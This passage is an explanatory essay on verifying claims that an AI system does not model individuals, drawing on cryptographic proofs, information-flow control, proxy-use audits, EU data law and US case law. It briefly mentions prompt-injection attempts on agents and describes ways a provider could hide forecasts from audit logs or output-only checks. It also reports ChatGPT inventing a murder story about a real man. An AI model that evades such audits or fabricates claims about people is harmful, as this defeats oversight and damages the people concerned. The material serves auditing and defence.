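where A is the declared training procedure. The auditor still has to assume that c is a commitment to the real data set. She sees only a fingerprint, and the equations hold equally well if D includes every letter Pell ever wrote. They also hold if the provider proved the training of one model and then put another into service.

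The auditor can narrow the first gap by asking questions about the committed data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a provider proves that the committed data produced the committed weights and then answers auditors' queries with further proofs. An auditor could ask how many documents contain the name "Ruth Pell" and get a provably correct count. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) builds the data policy into the proof, which fails if the provider swaps in a sample that the policy does not allow. In both cases somebody must first write a rule that a program can check, such as "no document that contains Ruth Pell's name" rather than "no document about Ruth Pell".

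Another approach is to have someone other than the provider control the training data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a public trust that would collect training data, license it to developers and check that they used nothing else. The proposal's main purpose is to share the profits of AI more widely, but such a trust could also remove Pell's letters and publish the fingerprint c itself. The auditor would then rely on the trust to establish what the data set contains, and on the proof to establish that the provider used it.

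Proving how a model was trained takes less computation than it used to, but still far too much for a large model's main training. *zkDL* (2023) introduced the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training, which took just under a second per update for a network with 10 million weights. In Xia and colleagues' proofs of fine-tuning, the largest models have 3 to 13 billion weights, and proving one step takes 122 to 249 seconds, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving a month of training would take 83 years on the same hardware. The fine-tuning also trains only a small set of added weights while the rest of the model stays fixed, so the proofs do not cover anything the fixed part learned earlier, such as the contents of a newspaper column.

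*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by proving a property of the finished model. The provider commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses a text, and the provider proves how well the committed model predicts it. For a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. The auditor could choose one of Pell's letters and be sure that the provider had neither tuned the model to the test nor misreported the score. However, this is still a membership test, which often misses texts that a model did train on.

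### Keeping restricted data in separate parts

Instead of proving that Pell's letters are absent, a provider can confine them to a part of the system that it switches off when it deals with her. Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, define what this should achieve by extending non-interference to training data. They divide the data into domains, such as one company's documents or one person's letters, and attach to every query x a policy a, which lists the permitted domains. A model M satisfies non-interference for that policy if, whenever two data sets D and D′ agree on all the permitted domains,

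M trained on D gives the same output as M trained on D′, for every query x under policy a.

"Output" here means the probability of each possible answer. If Pell's letters are in a forbidden domain, replacing them with blank pages before training must leave all of these probabilities exactly the same.

An ordinary model can't meet this requirement, because training mixes all the data into the same weights. The provider could leave out the restricted data, but then permitted users couldn't benefit from it either. It could fine-tune a model for every combination of domains, but 20 domains have more than a million combinations. Tiwari and colleagues trained one small module per domain and attached the modules to a shared model. For each query, the system picks the most relevant permitted modules and combines them. The rule for picking modules must not depend on forbidden data either. Many existing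 modular models learn that rule from the whole data set, so the choice of modules can reveal something about the forbidden data.

With GPT-2 and a similar model, OPT, the modular design predicted text 38 percent better than a model trained only on public data, and computer code 44 to 62 percent better, as measured by perplexity. These figures indicate how much a provider loses by leaving restricted data out. The modules added at most 1.9 percent to the response time when they ran in parallel.

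The method suits a company with a few hundred projects better than a country with five million residents. Tiwari and colleagues warn that one module per user could be prohibitively expensive at that scale, and that differential privacy may then be the more natural choice. A module or model fine-tuned on one resident's letters is also likely to be a person model. The claim that no such model is stored would then be false, but the auditor would know where the model is and could check whether the system had loaded it.

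Retrieval avoids this by keeping restricted records in a database rather than in the model's weights. The system fetches only the records that the policy allows, using ordinary database access controls, and deleting a record takes effect immediately. Retrieval works less well when a system must absorb a lot of material, and Tiwari and colleagues note that a model may need fine-tuning before it can make good use of what it fetches. A housing office needs only a few facts about each resident, so retrieval seems the better design there.

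### Following the data through an agent

Once a system has fetched a record, the provider has to control where the record's contents go. This is difficult with agents, which are programs that call a language model repeatedly, pass the answers to tools and sometimes run code that the model has written. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes LLMbda, a programming language for agents that tracks the contents automatically. Every value carries a label, such as "secret", and anything computed from it inherits the label. A conversation with the language model takes on the labels of all the messages sent to it, and so do the model's replies. A check before the step that sends an offer can then stop anything with a forbidden label.

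Tracking is easy to get wrong. Suppose a program sets Pell's priority to "normal" and changes it to "low" if her letters mention a withdrawal. A flawed tracker might add the "secret" label only when the priority changes. If the letters mention no withdrawal, her priority stays "normal" without a label, and anyone who sees it can infer that the letters don't mention one. Garby and colleagues found a flaw of this kind in CaMeL, a leading earlier system. LLMbda halts a program that tries to add to or clear a public conversation if it reached that step because of a secret.

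They proved a non-interference theorem for every program in the language, including programs that the model writes as it runs, and checked the proof in Lean. Roughly, if two runs differ only in their secret inputs, their public outputs have the same probabilities. The theorem makes one allowance, because a secret may affect whether a run finishes at all. If the two runs fail to finish with probabilities u₁ and u₂, then

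distance between the public outputs ≤ (u₁ + u₂) / 2,

where 0 means that the outputs are equally likely in both runs. With failure rates of 2 and 4 percent, the distance is at most 0.03.

The theorem describes the same program that runs the agents, so there is no separate implementation that could contain a mistake the proof doesn't cover. On a set of banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda resisted all but two of 1,296 attempts to hijack it with instructions hidden in its data. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with policy checks turned off, and turning those checks on halves CaMeL's score. The guarantee therefore doesn't have to make an agent much less useful, at least on these tasks.

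The theorem compares two runs that use the same language model, and takes the model as given. If the weights already hold facts about Pell from her newspaper column, those facts enter the conversation without a label and can influence her offer. An unlabeled email about her from a colleague can do the same. The theorem can therefore support the claim that an offer did not depend on a specified set of letters, but not the claim that it didn't depend on any forecast of her.

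### Finding a forecast inside a program

Banning any influence from the letters may also be too strict, because the housing office has good reason to read them for Pell's new address. The office then needs a way to distinguish a permitted use from a forecast. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) provides one. Under its definition, a program makes proxy use of protected information if one of the program's intermediate results is strongly associated with that information and also causally influences the output.

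Suppose the housing program contains these steps:

- date_changes = the number of letters in which the resident moved an agreed date
- needs_followup = yes if date_changes is 2 or more, otherwise no
- if needs_followup is yes and no local flat is vacant, move the resident down the list

The name "needs_followup" sounds like office routine. To test what it does, the auditor takes 100 residents who share Pell's age, job and income and had all accepted a post in another town. Of these, 20 later withdrew. The value was "yes" for 20 residents, including 18 of those who withdrew.

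Datta and colleagues measure the association between an intermediate result U and the protected information Z by

association = 1 − [H(U | Z) + H(Z | U)] / H(U, Z),

where H(U | Z) is the uncertainty about U that remains for someone who knows Z, and H(U, Z) is the uncertainty about both together. The result is 0 for unrelated quantities and 1 for a perfect proxy. Here it is 1 − (0.229 + 0.229) / 0.951, or about 0.52. All 100 residents have the same population baseline, so the association must come from information about individuals. In effect, needs_followup is a forecast of who will withdraw.

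To measure influence, the auditor replaces a resident's value of needs_followup with that of another resident chosen at random, keeps her other inputs the same, and calculates how often the decision changes. The two values differ with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The difference changes the decision only when no local flat is vacant, which is true half the time, so the influence is 0.16. In one of their tests, Datta and colleagues described an expression with 0.1 on both measures as relatively strong proxy use.

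They have a person decide whether a proxy is acceptable. In a model that predicted students' grades, short study time was a proxy for alcohol use, but they thought the model could reasonably use it because study time is plainly relevant to grades.

The association has to hold in both directions. Pell's letters as a whole may predict her withdrawals, but nobody could reconstruct the letters from a list of withdrawals, so reading them does not by itself count as proxy use. Under a one-way definition, almost any system with detailed inputs would count as using a proxy.

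The auditor also has to look inside the program, because a provider can hide a proxy from anyone who sees only the outputs. Datta and colleagues imagine a shop that uses purchase records to work out which customers are pregnant and sends them advertisements for baby products. To hide this, the shop sends the same advertisements to customers who are not pregnant and rarely look at advertising. The mailing list is then no longer associated with pregnancy, but the program still contains the step that predicts it.

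Datta and colleagues tested their method on decision trees, random forests and linear models, whose steps an algorithm can list and check one at a time. They proved that their algorithm finds every case of proxy use, as they define it, in these programs. Linear models are harder to check than trees because any group of terms could act as the proxy, and 30 terms form more than a billion groups.

A large language model has no list of separate steps. An auditor could treat each layer's internal state as an intermediate result, but a state that contains a forecast along with thousands of other facts would have an association close to 0, because the unrelated information lowers the measure. She would need to know which part of the state to test. Datta and colleagues also proved that no definition based only on a program's inputs and outputs can meet four natural requirements for proxy use. The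 verdict therefore depends on how someone divides the program into steps, and there is no agreed way to divide a neural network. A forecast could also be spread over many weak proxies, none of which exceeds the threshold.

For models of any size, the method also requires the auditor to know the protected fact for a large sample of people, as a probe does, and assumes that the provider is not trying to evade it.

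### Records of what the system did

To check the no-use claim, the auditor needs a record of each decision, and attested hardware can make such records hard to fake. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that isolates a program from the rest of the computer. It can sign the program's output together with a fingerprint of the program. As Allen and colleagues explain, anyone can then check the signature to confirm which program produced the output. This method is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but the auditor must trust the chip's manufacturer and the design of the protected area.

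Suppose an auditor has inspected a housing program that cannot send an offer until it has logged everything it read, including retrieved records and tool outputs. Each log entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, and each offer carries the number of its entry. Residents can check that their offers are in the log, and the auditor can check that nobody has removed an entry. If the entry for Pell's offer lists only her age, her family size and the vacant flats, the program did not read her letters for that decision.

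Somebody also has to read the log, which would hold private information about people across an entire country. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggested that an AI system could review such sensitive material and report only a harmless result, such as "no violations". It estimated that this was one to four years away, and warned that a model capable enough for the work may not be trustworthy.

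A provider that doesn't want to rely on a chip manufacturer can attach a zero-knowledge proof to each answer. Xia and colleagues list a commercial system, Attestable, that does this for the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4 at 53 tokens per second, so proving a single answer is far more practical than proving a training run. Proofs are harder for agents that look things up. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that, in a standard theoretical model, no zero-knowledge proof system can cover every computation that consults an outside source. But proofs become possible for all such computations if the source signs each of its answers. A land registry or hospital that supplied records to the housing system would therefore have to sign them.

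Hardware attestation and proofs of answers cover only the copy of the system that produces them. The provider could run the same weights on an ordinary server, forecast Pell's reaction there and pass the result to the attested program as a harmless-looking input such as "priority code 7". The log would record the code but not its origin. The auditor can make this harder by requiring a signed source for every input. Pell could also encrypt new letters so that only the attested program can open them, but that would not protect letters the provider already holds on ordinary disks.

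The forecast may also never be written down. If the program loads Pell's letters to find her address, the log records a permitted reason for reading them, but the model may still have predicted in its internal states what she will decide next. Storing those states for every one of the program's decisions would take enormous space. A log can instead keep the exact input, the model version and the random seed, so that an auditor can repeat a decision and examine the states then. The rounding differences that complicate checks of training logs can also alter a repeated decision, so the provider also needs software, of a kind Allen and colleagues describe, that fixes the order in which graphics chips add numbers.

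### Predicting someone whose data the system never had

All of these methods could work perfectly and still leave a system that predicts Pell well from other people's scattered remarks about her.

Datta and colleagues saw something similar with much simpler data. They trained a decision tree on census records to predict who had a high income, leaving out marital status, which they treated as protected. The tree instead used a column on family relationships that held practically the same information. When they removed that column too and retrained the tree, it combined age, sex and investment losses into another proxy for marital status.

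A provider can respond by excluding more data, such as every document that names Pell and then every document about her hospital ward. Each exclusion should move the system's forecasts of her closer to the population baseline, but it can't make them less accurate than the baseline, and the system can still act on a baseline forecast. The objection therefore defeats the no-capacity claim and any no-stored-model claim that depends only on leaving out the person's own records.

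It has less force against the no-use claim. Datta and colleagues accept that a well-informed provider can always infer some sensitive facts, but ask that its system "simulate ignorance" by not letting those facts affect its decisions. For some decisions, a provider can make that easy to check. Suppose a small program ranks residents by only four values: the number of children from 0 to 6, whether the home is overcrowded, medical need on a scale from 0 to 3, and years on the waiting list from 0 to 20. An auditor can run all 7 × 2 × 4 × 21 = 1,176 possible combinations and confirm that two residents with the same four values always get the same rank, whatever anyone knows or predicts about them.

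This is a complete proof of non-interference for the ranking, which black-box tests of a large model can never provide. However, the program can't respond to a need that the four values don't capture, and a forecast could still enter through those values. If a language model reads Pell's letters to assess her medical need, her score could depend on a prediction of what she will accept, just as needs_followup did. The provider would have to leave that score to a doctor or submit the scoring program to the same checks.

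## What regulators and courts accept as evidence

Few systems are simple enough for an auditor to test every possible input. Regulators and courts still have to judge negative claims, such as a company's assurance that its model contains no personal data, or a prosecutor's assurance that he did not use something he had heard. They can seldom get proof, so much depends on who has to produce the evidence and who loses if there is none.

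### When a model counts as anonymous

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If a model contains no such information, the GDPR does not apply to the model itself, so providers have an incentive to claim that their models are anonymous. In 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national authorities, how a provider could demonstrate that a model is anonymous.

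Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood of extracting that person's data directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, deliberately or by accident, are both "insignificant". Authorities have to consider every means that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the technology available. They may therefore expect more testing of a public model than of one that only a company's employees can use.

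A provider can't pass by pointing out that its weights contain no readable records. The Board accepts that training can leave personal data "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that what comes out may be inaccurate and still be personal data. It lists the evidence that an authority may consider:

- how the provider chose its sources, and whether it excluded unsuitable ones
- how it filtered the data, reduced the amount of personal data or replaced names with codes
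- training methods that limit memorization, such as differential privacy
- measures that keep personal data out of the model's answers
- audits and code reviews which confirm that the developers built what they had planned
- tests against known attacks, including membership inference and attempts to make the model repeat its training data
- documents such as risk assessments, the data protection officer's advice, and reports on who tested the model, how and with what results

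None of these is decisive, and the Board warns that passing a test is evidence only of resistance to the attacks tried. But if an authority can't confirm from the documents that the provider's measures worked, it may find that the provider has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, sets out a procedure in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). A provider that trains a model on personal data must document its analysis of the model's status under the GDPR and, in most cases, include the results of attacks on the model. These tests are needed when there are warning signs such as names or faces in the data, duplicated records, people with unusual characteristics, or a large number of weights relative to the amount of data. If a provider concedes that its model holds personal data but claims that the system around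 it keeps the data from getting out, it must always test that system.

The CNIL recommends starting with easy attacks. In its example, a hospital takes a language model trained on public text and fine-tunes it on medical reports with the names removed. Simple questions extract personal data from the public text, but nothing from the reports. The hospital can stop testing and assume that the reports are as exposed as the public text, or it can try harder attacks to find out. It can't treat the failure of the easy attack as evidence that the reports are safe.

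The CNIL is similarly cautious about other negative results and recommends that providers repeat their analysis as attacks improve. If someone later extracts personal data, the CNIL may require the provider to retrain or withdraw the model, although a provider that did careful work and could not have foreseen the new attack may escape liability. Both authorities accept tests that the provider runs itself, so even an outsider who distrusts the provider has to rely on its reports.

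The anonymity test also covers only people in the training data, and it doesn't measure whether the model can make predictions about anyone. Another of the CNIL's examples is a model that predicts lung cancer from people's location, medical history and habits. Some areas have few patients in the data, so the model's scores might reveal whether one of those patients has cancer, and the CNIL wants the provider to test for that. The test doesn't cover a woman whose records the provider never had, even though the model might predict the disease in her too.

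The test also doesn't cover letters that a provider puts into the model's context to forecast Ruth Pell's decisions, so a finding that the model is anonymous is no evidence about whether the provider makes such forecasts. The GDPR would still apply to that use, and its profiling rules might too.

Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which the Board adopted as a draft in July, anonymity can also depend on who has the data. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the same data set can be personal for one party and anonymous for another. What a model has learned about "the night nurse on the third floor" might be anonymous for a developer who cannot identify her, but not for a housing office that has the hospital's staff list. A developer's finding of anonymity may therefore not hold for its customers.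 PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* (2026) reports that the draft also covers identifying people by inference, but this is still a matter of identity rather than of forecasting behavior.

The legal definition of personal data has not changed, though the European Commission tried to narrow it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Under one amendment, data would not necessarily be personal just because somebody could use it to identify an individual. The EDPB and EDPS (2026), the second of which supervises the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers to reject it. According to an April 2026 note from the Council of the EU, a majority of member states wanted the amendment deleted. Tar (2026), in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*,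 describes a narrower idea from September, under which coded data would not be personal for an organization that can't identify the individual. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position governments agreed in October keeps the existing definition. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, and the existing definition remains in force until Parliament and the governments agree on a change.

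### An invented murder

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but it correctly gave his home town, Trondheim, and his number of sons. The privacy group noyb (2025) filed a complaint on his behalf with the Norwegian data protection authority, arguing that OpenAI had broken the GDPR's rule that personal data must be accurate. Noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model.

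The correct details about Holmen don't establish that the model had any information about him. About 4 percent of Norwegians live in Trondheim, so guessing that town for a random Norwegian would be right roughly one time in 25, and the match provides less than five bits of evidence. Many people also ask chatbots about themselves, and only the most striking answers reach a regulator. The match on his three sons adds to the evidence, but probably not enough to rule out coincidence.

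ChatGPT stopped repeating the story after OpenAI gave it web search. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) argues that the false data may still be in the model, and that Holmen can't be sure it is gone unless OpenAI retrains the whole model. In an earlier dispute about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI had told noyb that it could block data in response to certain prompts but not correct it. But retraining would settle less than noyb suggests, because if the model made the story up, there was no record of it to remove, and the retrained model could make up another.

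The complaint is still pending, with no decision listed on noyb's case page a year and eight months after filing. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has taken over as the lead authority. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, considers whether an invented statement about a real person is personal data at all, a question that comes before accuracy. The article's answer depends on whether the statement appears to be fiction or fact. ChatGPT presented the murders as a well-known criminal case, so its statement would probably count as personal data.

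If invented statements about a person count as personal data under the GDPR, a provider is responsible for what its system produces about people even when it stores no model of them. Otherwise, OpenAI might be able to say truthfully that it held nothing on Holmen, and it would have no duty under that law to correct the invented story about him.

### Forecasts of crime

The EU's AI Act comes closer to a no-use rule, because it bans a type of forecast. Since February 2025 it has prohibited using AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment is based solely on profiling or personality traits. The examples of such traits in its preamble include nationality, number of children, debts and type of car. The ban applies even if the forecasts are no better than the population baseline. The amendments that the European Parliament approved in June keep the law's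 main provisions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026).

Disputes are likely to be about the word "solely". The ban does not apply to software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime that is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Suppose a police program gives a man a 12 percent risk of committing burglary, and the police say the figure reflects his age, his address, his debts and a witness who saw him near a break-in. An inspector could check this by rerunning a thousand such files with the sightings removed. If no score changed, the police could hardly claim that the sightings had contributed.

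To run this test, the inspector needs access to the program. Other software that police use to assess the risk of offending is high-risk under the Act, which gives authorities full access to such systems' documentation and to their training and testing data. Authorities can demand the source code only if they need it to judge compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. High-risk systems must also keep automatic logs, but these generally have to be kept for only six months, so the log of an older decision may be gone.

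### Orders to destroy a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered several companies to destroy models built with data the companies should not have collected or kept. One was Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever. Everalbum promised to delete the photos of users who deactivated their accounts, but kept them. It also used customers' photos to develop facial recognition. In 2021, the FTC gave the company 90 days to destroy any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users. As proof, Everalbum had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had done so.

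The FTC used the same kind of proof in 2022, when it required WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) to destroy algorithms built with data its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 it ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, to destroy the images and any models derived from them. Rite Aid had to swear that it had complied and to tell other companies that had received the images to delete them.

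These orders apply to a model because of the data used to train it, so nobody has to check whether the model has unlearned anything. If Everalbum trained a model on even one customer's face, it must delete the whole model. But usually only the company knows which models used the photos. The FTC can demand records and further sworn reports, but even a thorough search could not rule out a hidden copy. Still, an executive who lies in the sworn statement commits a crime, and a former employee or a leaked file could expose the lie years later.

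### Different prices for the same eggs

Sometimes the only evidence comes from customers. In December 2025, Consumer Reports, the policy group Groundwork Collaborative and the news organization More Perfect Union published a study of prices on the grocery delivery service Instacart. More than 400 volunteers in several cities looked up the same products from the same stores at the same time. About three quarters of the products had more than one price, and the highest was up to 23 percent above the lowest. At one Safeway in Washington, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper.

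Instacart replied that retailers were running randomized price tests that used no personal, demographic or individual behavioral data. It ended the tests later that month. The study showed that customers didn't all pay the same price, but it didn't refute Instacart's reply, because random assignment would produce this kind of difference.

To test the reply, the researchers would have to compare prices with facts about the shoppers. Suppose 200 volunteers, half with high incomes, each see one of two egg prices. If prices were assigned at random, about 50 people in each income group should get the higher price. If 65 of the richer shoppers and 35 of the others got it, the gap of 30 percentage points would be more than four times its standard error of 7 points, and the claim of randomness would be hard to believe. An even split would be evidence only about income, and the system might still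 be using something the researchers had not recorded. Randomly assigning different shopping histories to otherwise identical accounts would better show whether those histories affect prices.

If the same shopper got the high price every week, that wouldn't prove the company had modeled that shopper. Companies running price tests often assign each account to a price group at random and keep it there for the whole test.

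A random price test can also produce the information needed for a person model. If one shopper buys eggs at $4.79 and her neighbor doesn't, the company has learned something about what each of them will pay. Instacart's assurance was about how the prices were set, so even strong evidence for it would not show what anyone did with the shoppers' responses.

### Testimony that prosecutors may not use

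American criminal courts have dealt with a version of the no-use claim for more than fifty years. The Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to give self-incriminating testimony, but the government can override a refusal by granting immunity. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that the government may still prosecute the witness, but may not use the testimony or anything the testimony led it to. If the witness reveals that he threw a gun into a lake, prosecutors can't use his statement or a gun they found because of it.

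The Court placed the burden of proof on the prosecutors, who must show that their evidence comes from "a legitimate source wholly independent of the compelled testimony". Denying that they used the testimony is not enough. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that only the government could trace how information had moved through its own offices, and that even an honest prosecutor could not be certain that none of his many investigators had used it. An honest provider of a large AI system has similar difficulty being certain that no part of the system has modeled or forecast a particular person.

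*United States v. North* (1990) tested how far the rule goes. In 1987 Oliver North, a former member of the National Security Council staff, testified to Congress under immunity about secret arms sales to Iran and the diversion of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. Millions watched on television. The prosecutors knew he would testify, so they sealed their existing evidence beforehand and tried to avoid all coverage of the hearings. A jury convicted North on three counts. But many of the witnesses had followed his testimony, and it may have refreshed or changed some of their memories.

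The appeals court set the convictions aside. It held that a witness's use of North's testimony counted as prohibited use even if the prosecutors had avoided learning what he said, and it required the trial judge to examine the evidence witness by witness and, if necessary, line by line. The prosecutors could meet their burden by showing that a witness had never been exposed to North's testimony, or that what the witness said at trial matched a record made before the exposure. In 1991 Robert McFarlane, a former national security adviser and an important witness, said that North's testimony had influenced his own, and the prosecutors dropped the case.

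A housing office could offer similar evidence by showing that the program that ranked Pell had never received her letters, or that the office had published a fingerprint of the ranking before the letters arrived. If the program had already processed the letters, the office would be in McFarlane's position, because neither a person's account nor a neural network's output can reliably show what a decision would have been without information already taken in. But the office could run a fresh copy of the program without the letters and compare the rankings, which nobody could do with McFarlane.

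The appeals court required only that each item be more likely than not free of North's testimony. That standard can leave a lot of doubt about whether a whole case is untainted. If a court is 95 percent sure that each of 50 independent witnesses is untainted, the probability that all 50 are is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. A provider that clears its decisions one at a time could face the same problem over thousands of residents.

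Placing the burden of proof on the party with the knowledge changes who loses when evidence is missing, though it creates no new evidence. Suppose 100 providers promise not to forecast residents' choices, 80 keep the promise, and 60 of those 80 have reliable records to prove it. If residents had to prove a breach without access to the systems, all 20 providers that broke the promise might escape liability. If providers had to prove compliance, the 60 with records would be cleared and the other 40 would lose, even though 20 of them had kept the promise.

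A legislature might accept that error rate when the alternative is that the state imprisons a person using her forced testimony, but reject it when the issue is grocery prices. The unfair losses should also become rarer, because an honest provider can avoid them by keeping better records or by not letting the system read the letters.
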